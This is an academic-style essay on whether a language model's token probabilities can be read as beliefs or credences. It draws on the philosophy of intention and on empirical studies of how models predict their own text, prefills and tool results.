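The entry is undefined because the expert never finds a frog, so the model had assigned that outcome zero probability. An agent can learn from the results of its action, but not from the mere fact that it acted.

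The problem also arises when the expert makes mistakes. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If a model treats its own pull as the expert's, its odds that this arm is the best, compared with any other single arm, rise by a factor of 6. If the arm then pays nothing, the odds fall only by a factor of 3, so each losing pull still doubles them.

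In one of three simulated runs with this mistake, the model pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. The model settled on arm 1 in only one of the three runs. When it treated its pulls as interventions, it pulled arm 1 in at least four of the last five rounds of all three runs.

#### Delusions in language models

In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are actions. Ortega and colleagues point out that a standard sequence model has no built-in distinction between the two, and uses both as evidence when it predicts the next token. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that can't identify a research paper's author and outputs "Maxwell" as a guess. The guess is then part of the text, and the model may continue as if Maxwell were the author.

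Suppose a model gave "Maxwell" a probability of 0.2 when it guessed a paper's author, and 0.95 the next time the author's name came up. If these were credences, the model would have become nearly certain of the author without learning anything. The same rise could be reasonable if a user had written "Maxwell", because the user might have seen the paper. What we can infer about the model's beliefs from the rise depends on who wrote the name and what they knew.

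The difference disappears when the model already has the relevant information. If it can see where the prize is before it chooses, its choice adds nothing new, and both calculations give the same answer. Likewise, a model that knows Fincher directed *Fight Club* isn't misled by writing his name. In written reasoning, later steps can safely rely on a step that records a calculation the network really carried out, but a guess carries the same risk as "Maxwell".

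Training can teach a model to treat its own words differently from text it did not write. Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act, then training it on what the expert would have done in the same situation. Douglas and colleagues prove, for the simplified settings they study, that retraining a model on its own actions also removes the delusions, without an expert. They note that much of the training that turns base models into assistants includes such a step.

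### Estimating and deciding

Anscombe (1957) opens *Intention* with the difference between predicting something and expressing an intention to do it, but refuses to base a philosophical account on our intuitive grasp of that difference. Both can take the form "I am going to...", but "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, and "I am going to take a walk" normally states a decision. According to Marušić and Schwenkler's *Agency and Evidence*, Anscombe's view is that an estimate of the future rests on reasons to think something likely, whereas an intention rests on reasons to make it happen.

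The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* retells Anscombe's best-known illustration. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he puts in his basket. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper has made a mistake in what he put in the basket. Philosophers say the two lists have different directions of fit.

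The probabilities a model assigns to a user's words resemble the detective's list. When users write something else, the probabilities are wrong, and pretraining corrects such errors. The probabilities for the model's own reply resemble the shopper's list in that the reply is generated from them. Reward training adds a second resemblance, because developers then change the probabilities to get better replies rather than to match existing text. Supervised fine-tuning falls in between, because it adjusts the probabilities in the model's own turn, but only to match responses that someone has already written.

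Marušić and Schwenkler show how the two attitudes can differ even when the odds are the same. You want to run a marathon that allocates places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place and, if you get one, an 80% chance of following through and running. You can't decide to win the lottery, but you can decide to run. If you do and also treat the second 80% as a forecast, you contradict yourself, because you are set on running yet give yourself a one-in-five chance of not doing it. They argue that evidence of difficulty should affect how you prepare and whether you consider the project worth the effort, without turning your decision into an estimate.

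### Whether deliberation crowds out prediction

Decision theorists have debated a more precise version of this problem, which is whether a person choosing between two actions can also have a credence about which one they will choose. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that they can't, and Levi coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person can't be certain which option they will choose, from a strong one, that they can't assign any probability to their options, even 0.55.

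#### The betting argument

The argument assumes that bets reveal credences. If you are equally willing to buy or sell a bet that costs 90 and pays 200 if you win, your betting rate is 90/200, so your credence that you will win is 0.45.

Bets on your own actions don't work this way. In Rabinowicz's reconstruction of Spohn's argument, you prefer action B to action A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a gain of 5, so you take it and do A. A bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to payout but offers a gain of only 2, so you refuse it. Your decision depends on the gain, not the ratio, so no betting rate can serve as your credence that you will do A.

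Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, rejects probabilities for one's current options because they would leave principles of rational choice with nothing to rule out. Suppose you prefer A to B and someone offers you a bet that you will do A. You can take the bet and then do A, so any price up to the full payout is acceptable, and your betting rate is 1. If that is your credence, you are certain to do A. Levi holds that an action you are certain not to do isn't an option for you, so B was never an option. The only available options would then be the rational ones. He considers such probabilities useless for deliberation, though not incoherent in themselves.

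#### Replies to the argument

Rabinowicz answers that offering the bet changes what it is supposed to measure. The offer gives you a new reason to do A, which makes A more likely. Ordinary bets therefore can't measure your probability of doing A, but you may still have one. He describes an arrangement that would avoid the interference. You commit to a bet on A without any idea whether you will have to buy or sell it, so the commitment gives you no reason to favour either action. If you judge such a commitment by its worst case, you accept it only when the ratio of price to payout equals your probability of doing A.

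He also thinks these probabilities can be useful, because there is little point in spending time on an option that looks unattractive and that you are unlikely to choose. Levi was not persuaded. In his scenario, taking the bet and doing A is a single option under your control, so you have no doubt that you would do A after taking the bet.

James Joyce defends credences about one's own decisions on different grounds, which Liu and Price describe in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). He argues that a belief about what you will decide is self-fulfilling under the right conditions, and that having the belief provides the evidence for it. As one option comes to look better than the others, you become more confident that you will choose it, and deliberation normally ends when you are certain. Joyce agrees with Levi that being likely to do something is never a reason to do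 it. He thinks these credences explain how a decision causes an action but play no part in justifying the action.

Alan Hájek objects that the thesis leaves strange gaps in a person's credences. In an example of his quoted in Liu and Price's *Heart of DARCness* (2019), he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about where he will go, he can have none about whether she will worry. He also points out that people usually have more evidence about their own choices than onlookers do, so it would be odd if only onlookers could assign probabilities to those choices.

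#### Transparency

Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. Saying that she is still 75% confident would be misleading, and she hasn't yet settled on another level of confidence.

Liu and Price defend the thesis mainly by appealing to what philosophers call transparency. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you answer by considering whether it is raining, not by examining your own mind. Richard Moran extended this idea to action. When you ask yourself what you are going to do, you normally answer by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks "Will you have toast?" and then "Do you expect to order toast today?" For a guest who is still deciding, the second question only repeats the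 first. The guest does come to know what they will do, but by deciding, not from evidence about their habits.

Liu and Price concede that much of the dispute is about words. A phone in the guest's pocket could predict the breakfast order from past ones. Anyone who counts the guest and the phone as one agent can then say that this agent has a credence about its own choice. They also think Joyce and Levi largely agree, because both hold that deliberating agents can set aside evidence about what they are likely to do.

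In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova takes a more moderate position in reply to Hájek. A person can bet against their own New Year's resolution as a stranger would. But if they do this while deciding, they treat something that is up to them as if it were not. Evidence that they might fail is still useful, for example as a reason to find a training partner.

### Reading a model's reply as a credence

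These philosophers were writing about human agents, so applying their views to a language model is an inference. On Spohn and Levi's view, if a model is choosing its reply, it has no credence about which reply it will give. The 0.55 for "Yes" would then describe how it chooses, much as "I'll toss a coin for it" describes how someone picks a restaurant. A researcher could still use the number to predict the model's replies, because the view denies such credences only to the one choosing.

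If Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, the 0.55 could also be the model's own credence that it will say "Yes". Joyce's account is closer to how sampling works, because the probability the model gives to "Yes" helps to bring that answer about. But Joyce's agent normally continues deliberating until it is certain, whereas the model stops at 0.55 and a random draw picks the answer.

That draw makes it doubtful that the debate applies to sampling. Liu and Price describe a machine that moves left or right depending on the toss of an internal coin. It can assign each direction a probability of 50% during the toss, because the toss doesn't interrupt its assessment of the evidence. A network whose output goes to separate sampling software resembles this machine, and the arguments about deliberation don't rule out its predicting a draw that it doesn't control. But the prediction would be right only under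 ordinary sampling. If the software always picks the most likely token, the reply is always "Yes", and 0.55 is wrong as the model's prediction of its own reply.

Transparency suggests why a reply might still be better evidence of belief than a forecast of a user's words. A speaker who means to answer truthfully settles the question "What will I say?" by answering "Did Fincher direct it?", so the reply depends on what the speaker believes about the film. But the probability of the reply need not measure how sure the speaker is, since an honest speaker may simply give their best guess. The positions in the debate all concern credences about an action, so none of them implies that the probability of saying "Yes" is a credence that Fincher directed the film.

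### A base model sampling from itself

One could object that a prediction is still a prediction after someone samples from it. A base model computes the same distribution whether or not anyone samples from it, so its probabilities are still forecasts of human text and can still be wrong about it. Similarly, a weather program can generate one possible storm from its forecast without deciding that there will be a storm.

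Asvin G. and Lindsey give a reason to take this view of base models. During pretraining, nothing the model outputs affects what it reads next, so training doesn't reward it for modelling the consequences of its outputs or recognising its own text. The base models they tested predicted with almost the same entropy whether the preceding text was their own or another model's. In a document where someone has named Maxwell as the author, Maxwell probably is the author, and the base model's task is to continue such documents. On this view, "Maxwell" may be a mistake only when a person takes the continuation as an answer.

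The objection convincingly describes what a base model is trained to do, and it gives no reason to think the model has intentions. But a rule for acting doesn't require an intention. If a company connected a base model to an email account, the model's probabilities would determine how often it sent each message, even though nobody had adjusted them with the recipients in mind. The company would be using predictions as instructions, like a shopper who picks up the detective's list and buys whatever is on it.

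Even pretraining data can include text that an earlier model generated. Ortega and colleagues warn that learning from such text will confirm the model's existing biases. The new model learns to predict the earlier model's randomly drawn words as if a well-informed author had chosen them.

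## What changes when a model reads its own output

A model reads its own reply while generating it. Its average surprisal on that reply is not very informative, because the model scores the reply with the same probabilities it sampled from. The entropy of its next-token predictions is more informative, because the definition of entropy doesn't make it lower after the model's own words than after someone else's. If it is lower, either the model's text is easy for any reader to predict or the model predicts differently after its own words.

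### Better at its own text, worse at other people's

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of base versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with versions tuned on human feedback. The tuned models predicted existing text less accurately than their base models across nine collections, including Wikipedia, recent news and conversations with chat assistants. Further training on each collection did not close the gap.

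The tuned models were far more confident on their own text, where their most likely token had an average probability of nearly 0.9. For base models, the average was well below 0.7 on both their own text and human text. On human text, the tuned models spread their probability slightly more widely than the base models did, so tuning had not made them more confident on all text.

Li and colleagues suggest that a system that must write a long, coherent answer benefits from being able to predict what it will write later. They collected 100 replies to each of 80 prompts. On average, the most common run of ten words or word pieces appeared in 60% of a tuned model's replies to a prompt.

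A user's message is text written by a person, so these results apply directly to the 0.002 for "Sofia". A chat assistant may give a word a low probability partly because it has become worse at predicting what people write. The results are weaker evidence about the effect of authorship, because the model's own text also differed from the human text in subject and style. A tuned model's replies might be so formulaic that any reader could predict them.

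### Separating the author from the turn

Asvin G. and Lindsey began with a similar comparison, simulating conversations on 30 topics with a small Qwen model as the user and one of five post-trained models as the assistant. All five assistant models had lower entropy over the assistant's turns than over the user's. For Llama 3.1 70B, the median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies, which is close to certainty, and 1.74 nats on web pages, which is about the entropy of an even choice among six tokens.

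The web pages had human authors, but they also covered other subjects, did not answer a question and lacked the formatting that marks conversation turns. Any of these differences could have raised the entropy, so this gap can't be attributed specifically to authorship.

The next test controlled for most of these differences. Five models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answered the same 20 questions, such as how vaccines work. Each model then read all five sets of answers, each placed in the assistant's turn. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If Llama's answers were just easier to predict, all five models would have had their lowest entropy on Llama's. The pattern also held when every model played a pirate or a scientist.

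The researchers also tested Llama with the answers placed in the assistant's turn, in the user's turn and without any chat formatting. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three cases, but the difference was largest in the assistant's turn. A model's earlier answer pasted into a user's message is therefore not equivalent to another person's words, or to the same answer in the model's own turn.

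The base version of Llama showed no such advantage when it read the same answers, which is further evidence that the answers were not unusually predictable. But the base model hadn't written them, so this result doesn't show whether it would have an advantage on its own text. In a separate test of OLMo-3, each version read its own text, and the base model again showed essentially no difference.

The effect depended on model size. Models with about 70 billion parameters had entropy 0.1 to 0.4 nats lower on their own answers than on other models' answers. For models with around two billion parameters, the difference was absent or slightly reversed. The paper's abstract describes entropy as three to four times lower "across model families and size classes", which is hard to reconcile with the result for the smallest models. The difference is also much smaller than the 1.72-nat gap between the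 two medians for Llama. Medians and averages aren't directly comparable, but most of that gap probably has other causes.

#### When the difference appears in training

Asvin G. and Lindsey compared four versions of OLMo-3 32B, one from each stage of training. The table shows each version's entropy on its own text relative to its entropy on other models' answers.

| Version | In the assistant's turn | In the user's turn or without formatting |
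|---|---|---|
| Base model | Little difference | Little difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning | Lower | Higher |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | Lower | Lower |
| After training with checkable rewards | Lower, by a larger margin | Lower, by a larger margin |

The difference appears before reward training, which sharpens a model's output for other reasons. The two middle training stages use responses that people or models wrote beforehand, so the difference can develop without the model training on its own output. One explanation the researchers offer is that training only on the assistant's turns makes the model more confident there, and the resulting low surprisal then lowers entropy further.

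Each version of OLMo-3 read text it had written itself, so both the text and the reader changed from stage to stage. Later versions may write more predictable text. The five-model test could rule out this explanation because every model read every other model's answers, but in the test of training stages, the versions did not read each other's text.

### How one surprising word affects the next prediction

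A model could have lower entropy on its own text without representing who wrote it. Suppose a surprising word makes the model less certain about the next word. Text from other sources usually contains more surprising words than the model's own, so the model would have higher entropy on that text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this idea by adding a single token to a fixed text and measuring the entropy of the next prediction. Let $H$ be the entropy before the token appeared, $S$ the token's surprisal and $H'$ the entropy afterwards. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

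$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a \, \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

The term $S - H$ is the token's surprisal minus its expected value under the model. For example, suppose $H$ is 1 nat, $a$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0. A token with a surprisal of 2 nats would raise the entropy to 1.3 nats, one with 0.5 nats would lower it to 0.85, and one with 1 nat would leave it unchanged. When sampling at a temperature of 1, the expected value of $S - H$ is zero, so this term causes no steady drift in entropy.

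The slope $a$ was similar in three settings: a base model reading web pages, a post-trained model reading web pages, and a post-trained model about to answer a question. The intercept $\beta$ was near zero for web pages but strongly negative for chat. In chat, entropy therefore fell even after a token that was no more surprising than expected. All the chat measurements came from the start of a reply, where the first word may determine much of what follows, so $\beta$ might be different later in an answer.

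The researchers also found patterns of activity inside Llama that tracked the surprisal of the latest token. Pushing the network towards the high-surprisal pattern raised the entropy of its next prediction, and pushing it towards the low-surprisal pattern lowered it. This shows that the representation affects the output. By contrast, pushing the network along the pattern for entropy, over a range of 0.93 nats, changed the entropy of its chat predictions by only 0.04 nats.

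Surprisal probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The base model had a similar slope, but OLMo-3's base version showed no advantage on its own text. Asvin G. and Lindsey write that they don't know how the surprisal representation changes later entropy, or what else contributes. They list other possible cues, including a model's style, the traits of its usual character and its stored plans.

### Plans for a reply

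Post-trained models often settle on a subject before they start to write. Asvin G. and Lindsey gave a post-trained model and its base model eight open requests, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and sampled 50 replies to each. For every request, the post-trained model chose its most common subject more often than the base model chose its own, and it covered fewer subjects overall.

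They then started the reply with a prefill such as "Haggis is", taken from the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis. In the post-trained model, entropy over the rest of the reply was higher when the prefill followed the open request than when it followed the request about haggis, for all eight subjects. (One sentence in the paper says the opposite, but its plotted results, their caption and the abstract all support the direction given here.) The base model showed the reverse, presumably because naming a food narrowed down an open question.

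The model had written the prefill in both conditions, so authorship alone can't explain the result. Text that a model wrote for another request can still disrupt its predictions. A researcher therefore needs to know both whether the model wrote a passage and whether it did so in the current conversation.

#### Reporting a prefill

Asvin G. and Lindsey also asked Llama 3.1 70B directly whether someone else had written the start of its reply. In the system prompt, they told it that the chance of this was 50% and asked it to give a verdict after its answer. For five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered a correct verdict, the probability of "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99.

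The researchers then replaced the results that the model had stored while reading the open request with those from the matching specific request, without changing the stored results for the reply. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 for four subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. The replacement could work even when they made it after the reply was complete, just before the verdict. The model apparently compared the request with the reply only when it needed to give a verdict.

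This comparison doesn't use the representations of surprisal and entropy. Applying only the part of the replacement that overlapped with those representations left the model's verdict on who wrote the passage unchanged, while applying the rest reproduced the full effect. A model's statement about who wrote a passage is therefore not a report of the passage's surprisal.

Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar process, in which models check the text in their turn against earlier internal activity that reflects what they were going to write.

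### The same author in a different context

The probability a model assigns to its own text can change with the prompt. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had the base model Llama 3.1 8B write the first 100 tokens of poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals. They recorded the probability of each token, then measured the probabilities again with the same poems placed after a reworded request for a poem and after a request to rate one. The model wrote every poem, so only the framing varied.

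Their measure was the average distance between a token's original probability and its new one, ignoring whether it rose or fell.

| New request | Distance, first pair of prompts | Range over 12 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Write a poem, in other words | 0.010 | 0.010–0.024 |
| Rate a poem | 0.034 | 0.028–0.040 |

In the first pair, a request to rate the poem changed the probabilities about 3.5 times as much as a reworded request to write it. Over all pairs, the ratio was about 1.8. Four other models, three of them tuned to follow instructions, gave ratios between 1.5 and 2.1. The changes were modest. For Llama, the correlation between the original and new probabilities was above 0.97 in every pairing.

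The effect of the request weakened as the poem went on. In the curves fitted to the first pair of prompts, the distance for the rating request fell from about 0.041 at the tenth token to 0.020 at the hundredth, while the distance for the reworded writing request fell from 0.011 to 0.008. The gap also narrowed in two of the other models, but in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 the curves did not converge.

Marklová and colleagues interpret the difference as one between producing and perceiving language, but their procedure allows another explanation. They kept the user and assistant turns in every condition, which implies, though they don't say so outright, that the poem was always in the assistant's turn. If so, the user asked for a rating and the assistant replied with a poem. The probabilities may have changed because a poem is an odd answer to that request, which would also explain why the effect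 was strongest at the start. Putting the poem in the user's turn would help separate the two explanations.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (Asvin G., 2026) reports a small experiment that shows the same fading with characters. Llama 3.1 70B answered a question about the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. Asvin G. then scored each answer with its original system prompt and with a helpful-assistant prompt. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprisal was two to three times as high with the assistant prompt, but the gap had narrowed by the 80th token. He suggests that the model gradually infers from the text which character is speaking, much as an ideal predictor would update its guess about an author.

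### Whether low surprisal identifies the author

If a model could recognise its own text only by the text's low surprisal, it would also mistake memorised passages for its own. Asvin G. tested this by asking Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various passages, mostly one-sentence summaries of news articles, and recording the probability it assigned to the answer "Me".

| Passage | Probability of "Me" |
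|---|---|
| The model's own summaries, at temperatures up to 1 | 0.85–0.88 |
| Its summaries in the character of a librarian | 0.89 |
| Its summaries in the character of a pirate | 0.05 |
| Summaries by people | Near 0 |
| Famous texts, such as the Declaration of Independence | Near 0 |

The model had very low entropy on famous texts but still denied having written them, so low surprisal alone doesn't lead it to claim authorship. It also didn't reliably claim the pirate's summaries, although it had written them, and it claimed its base model's summaries about as confidently as its own. Its answers corresponded more to how closely a passage resembled the Assistant's writing than to who had produced it.

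Surprisal still has some influence. Across 22 characters, the model was less likely to claim a summary when its entropy on that summary was much higher as the Assistant than as the character that wrote it (correlation −0.81). The results that Asvin G. and Lindsey cite from other researchers are also mixed. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) found that models acting as judges prefer text with low perplexity whoever wrote it, while Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found that perplexity poorly predicted whether Llama 3 8B claimed a text. Both findings could be right if judging quality and naming an author depend on different mechanisms.

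Whether perplexity can distinguish a model's text from human text also depends on the context. In *LLM Self-Recognition*, Ardoin, Schäfer and Wunder (2026) compared four models' summaries of BBC articles with summaries by journalists, and trained a probe to tell them apart. The table gives the AUC as a percentage.

| Model | Perplexity, with the original prompt | Perplexity, summary alone | Probe, summary alone |
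|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.7 | 32.3 | 100.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2 | 47.9 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99.4 | 47.5 | 99.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 97.1 | 52.3 | 98.6 |

A model's own summary was highly predictable to it after the article and the request, but without that context it was no more predictable than a journalist's. For Ministral, the journalists' summaries tended to have lower perplexity without that context, possibly because its training data included them. A passage's surprisal therefore depends on the context in which the model reads it.

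The probe shows that the network's activity contains information about a summary's source even when perplexity doesn't, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. The probe also learned to separate a model's writing from people's, which is easier than separating it from another model's. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), most models rarely labeled any text as their own, and when they had to pick a text's author from ten models, they did little better than chance.

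### Noticing a prefill and abandoning it

Models also differ in what they do after someone inserts text into their turn. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used harmless questions of taste, such as whether independent or blockbuster games are better, and kept those that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text that favoured the other option. Afterwards, they asked the model whether it had written all the text in its turns, and checked whether its final answer had returned to its usual preference.

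Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, identified between 9% and 35% of these prefills, depending on how the researchers inserted them. It never disowned text it had written. But it often noticed a prefill or abandoned the prefill's position without doing both.

| Inserted text | Noticed, but kept the inserted preference | Returned to its usual preference without noticing |
|---|---|---|
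| The start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| A complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |

The style of the inserted text mainly affected whether models detected it, while its conflict with a model's usual preference mainly affected whether the model abandoned it. A model that drops a prefilled claim may therefore be returning to a stable preference without representing the claim as someone else's. A model may also continue with a claim and still answer, when asked, that it did not write it.

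The models' answers about authorship also depended on superficial cues. Claude Opus 4.5 distinguished its own turns from other models' turns well in transcripts of programming work but hardly at all in ordinary chats, while GPT-5.2 did the opposite. Some models were more likely to claim transcripts in which the work had succeeded. In one set of transcripts, software had added hidden formatting tags to GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude cited the tags as a reason for its answer. When Wang and colleagues asked models only to continue a conversation, the models almost never remarked on inserted text.

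### What to record with a probability

A sentence such as "The director of *Fight Club* was Sofia Coppola" can enter a model's context in several ways, and the turn's label doesn't distinguish all of them.

| How the sentence got there | Turn | Author |
|---|---|---|
| The user typed it | User | A person |
| The user pasted it from yesterday's answer | User | The same model, in another conversation |
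| A developer prefilled it | Assistant | A person or another model |
| The model has just generated it | Assistant | The same model, in this conversation |
| A web page that the model opened contains it | Tool | Often unknown |

Ignoring these differences could lead to large errors. Suppose a model finds two ten-token claims equally credible, but it wrote one and another model wrote the other. If its surprisal were 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token lower on its own claim, the range Asvin G. and Lindsey found for entropy in the largest models, it would assign that claim 2.7 to 55 times the probability of the other. A researcher who treated the probabilities as credences would wrongly conclude that the model found its own claim more credible. The researcher needs to know who wrote each claim, in which conversation, and, if a model wrote it, at what temperature.

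Position also matters, because a prompt or character has its strongest effect in the first few dozen tokens. The probability of a claim at the start of a passage therefore isn't comparable with that of a claim at the end. Within a claim, the probability of "Sofia" is still more informative than that of "Coppola", which is easy to predict once "Sofia" has appeared. Even at matching positions, two probabilities don't measure the same thing if the model uses one to choose its reply and the other to predict a user's words.

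#### Transcripts that include tool results

Many models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling programs and reading the results. Their transcripts mix their own words with large amounts of text from files, web pages and command lines. Asvin G. and Lindsey did not test such transcripts, and write that they don't know how such frequent alternation affects the difference between a model's own text and other text.

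Agent training usually leaves tool results out of the loss, just as assistant training leaves out user messages. Standard supervised training computes the loss only on the agent's own turns, according to *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026). In *ECHO* (2026), Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues examined reward training, which also leaves out tool results. Reward training raised Qwen3 8B's success rate on one set of command-line tasks from 34% to 55%, but barely changed how well the model predicted the command line's responses in another model's transcripts. When they also trained Qwen3 14B to predict the command line's responses, its cross-entropy on those responses fell from 0.24 to 0.07 on tasks like those in its training. The meaning of the probability a model assigns to a tool result therefore depends partly on which tokens its developers included in the loss.

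Studies seem to disagree about how a tool result affects the entropy of the words an agent writes next. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy rose sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each result, and rose more after web searches than after calculations. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that entropy often fell after tool results, in attempts that ended with wrong answers as well as right ones, so low entropy did not guarantee a correct answer. The findings may be compatible, since entropy could jump when a result arrives and then decline. The figures are hard to compare, however, because *AlphaDiana* calculated entropy from only the most likely tokens.

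Tool results can also be false, and surprisal doesn't reliably reveal when they are. In *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026) changed single tool results in 53 simulated customer-service tasks and scored them with Qwen3 8B. They measured the difference between each result's surprisal in the full conversation and its surprisal given only a description of the tool. A false payment method raised this difference in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct one had appeared word for word earlier in the conversation, and in none of the six where it had not. A false order status had no consistent effect, and the model could often detect it only by reasoning about the conversation or the shop's rules.

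The false status nevertheless had more influence on the model's next action. Among the cases where the model was not already almost certain what to do next, the false status changed the most likely action in 6 of 20, and the false payment method changed it in none of 16. In this experiment, surprisal was better at detecting a mismatch between strings than at showing which false information would affect the model's behaviour.

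Replacing a tool result with an error message raised the surprisal of the next tool result, which was identical in both versions, by a median of 0.085 nats per token. Two results later, the increase had shrunk to 0.008 nats. So the probability a model assigns to a tool result can depend on an earlier failure that has nothing to do with whether the result is true.

Xu and colleagues replayed a fixed list of correct actions instead of letting the model choose its own, so their results don't show whether a model predicts tool results differently after its own actions. To find out, researchers would have to keep the tool results the same and change only who wrote the actions between them.

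## What an internal state must do to be a belief

Representationalism is the view that a belief is an internal state with a content and a certain role. Someone who believes that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* has a state that represents him as its director and guides what they say and do. (Interpretationism, the main rival view, starts from behaviour instead.) To count the 0.002 probability a model assigns to "Sofia" in a user's message as a degree of belief, a representationalist would need to show that it is about the film, not just the next word, and that it guides what the model says and does as a belief would.

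### Tokens or the world

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's states are not about films. Their main thesis is that words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions and that language models lack the right intentions. Implicit beliefs are enough for them, even if a speaker couldn't put those beliefs into words. By implicit beliefs they mean internal states that correspond to things in some domain and vary systematically with the properties of those things. But they conclude that if a model has any implicit beliefs, these are "beliefs about the statistical correlations between tokens".

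Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons. Tokenization divides text into frequent strings of characters, not units of meaning. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or to sports equipment. The same kind of network can also process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish, and they see no way for it to encode which kind of data it has. Finally, developers train models from start to finish to predict tokens.

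The point about "bat" holds only for the vector that enters the network. Later layers revise it using the preceding words, so "bat" has a different vector in a text about cricket than in one about caves. The point about architecture isn't decisive either. Nerve cells from the eye and the ear carry similar electrical signals, but brains can still represent sights and sounds.

Their thought experiment about English* is harder to answer. English* has the same grammar as English but very different meanings, so "David Fincher" might name a bridge. If its speakers produced text with the same statistical properties as ours, a network trained on that text would plausibly learn exactly the same weights. Nothing inside the network would then determine whether its states were about a film director or a bridge.

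The thought experiment shows that weights alone don't determine what a state is about. Semantic externalists accept this for people too, because they think a word's reference depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the history of its use. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Mandelkern and Linzen, in which Lucy reads on a web page that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so Lucy's only belief about Peano is false, but it is still about Peano because she learned the name from people who use it for him. A network trained on English might inherit reference in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must intend to use the name as others do, and that a model can't have that intention. We can't tell from token probabilities whether borrowing a name's reference requires such an intention.

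Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that we can't infer what a network represents from what its training rewards. Millière and Buckner make a similar point when they describe the redescription fallacy. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. In the same way, a network might distinguish true claims from false ones because the distinction helps it predict text. Levinstein and Herrmann regard whether this happens as a largely empirical question, because accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some environments, and in others it can be better to have no beliefs at all.

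In their analogy, the investor's beliefs explain her orders to buy and sell, but the orders are not themselves beliefs. The 0.002 that the network assigns to "Sofia" may be like one of those orders. If the network represents Fincher as the director, that state could help produce the low probability, along with the network's estimate of who is writing. The probability would then be indirect evidence of a belief about the film, even though it is a probability for the next token.

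### Truth as a standard of correctness

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's states may represent the world, but argue that a base model's states are still not beliefs. Their argument has four steps:

1. A belief is defective if it is false.
2. What makes a model's internal state defective depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. A base model is supposed to match the probabilities of its training text, and nothing else.
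4. A false state is therefore not defective in a base model if it helps match the text, so none of the model's states is a belief.

They give imagination as an example of a state without this standard. If you are not the head chef of a French restaurant, it is a mistake to believe that you are, but not to imagine it. They also apply the argument to a network that builds a detailed model of the world. A simpler, inaccurate model would serve its purpose if it predicted the text better.

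The earlier banana example shows how much the two standards can differ. The probability of 0.61 for "green" is sound as a prediction of text but would be badly wrong as a credence that a given banana is green.

The idea that belief aims at truth is familiar in philosophy. It is more doubtful that a model's training objective alone sets the standard for its states. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that evolution favours genetic fitness, yet people track the truth in at least some domains. Natural selection would also favour a false belief that led to more offspring. If the selecting process alone set the standard, we would have to judge human beliefs by their effect on reproduction instead of their truth.

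A better account would allow a part to have its own function within the larger process. The heart's function is to pump blood, although natural selection preserved hearts because they helped animals survive and reproduce. Likewise, a state in a base model might have the function of tracking who directed a film, if training preserved the state because this tracking improved prediction. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that perception connects people to the world more directly. But evolution presumably gave perception the function of being accurate because accuracy helped animals survive and reproduce, so they would need to explain why training on text can't give a model's states a similar function.

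#### Training for truthfulness

Hofweber and colleagues think developers can add the missing standard. Human raters can reward truthful answers, engineers can connect a model to a camera, and developers can choose training text because it is true. Text that happens to be true isn't enough, because a state's function depends on what it is supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what the raters believe to be true.

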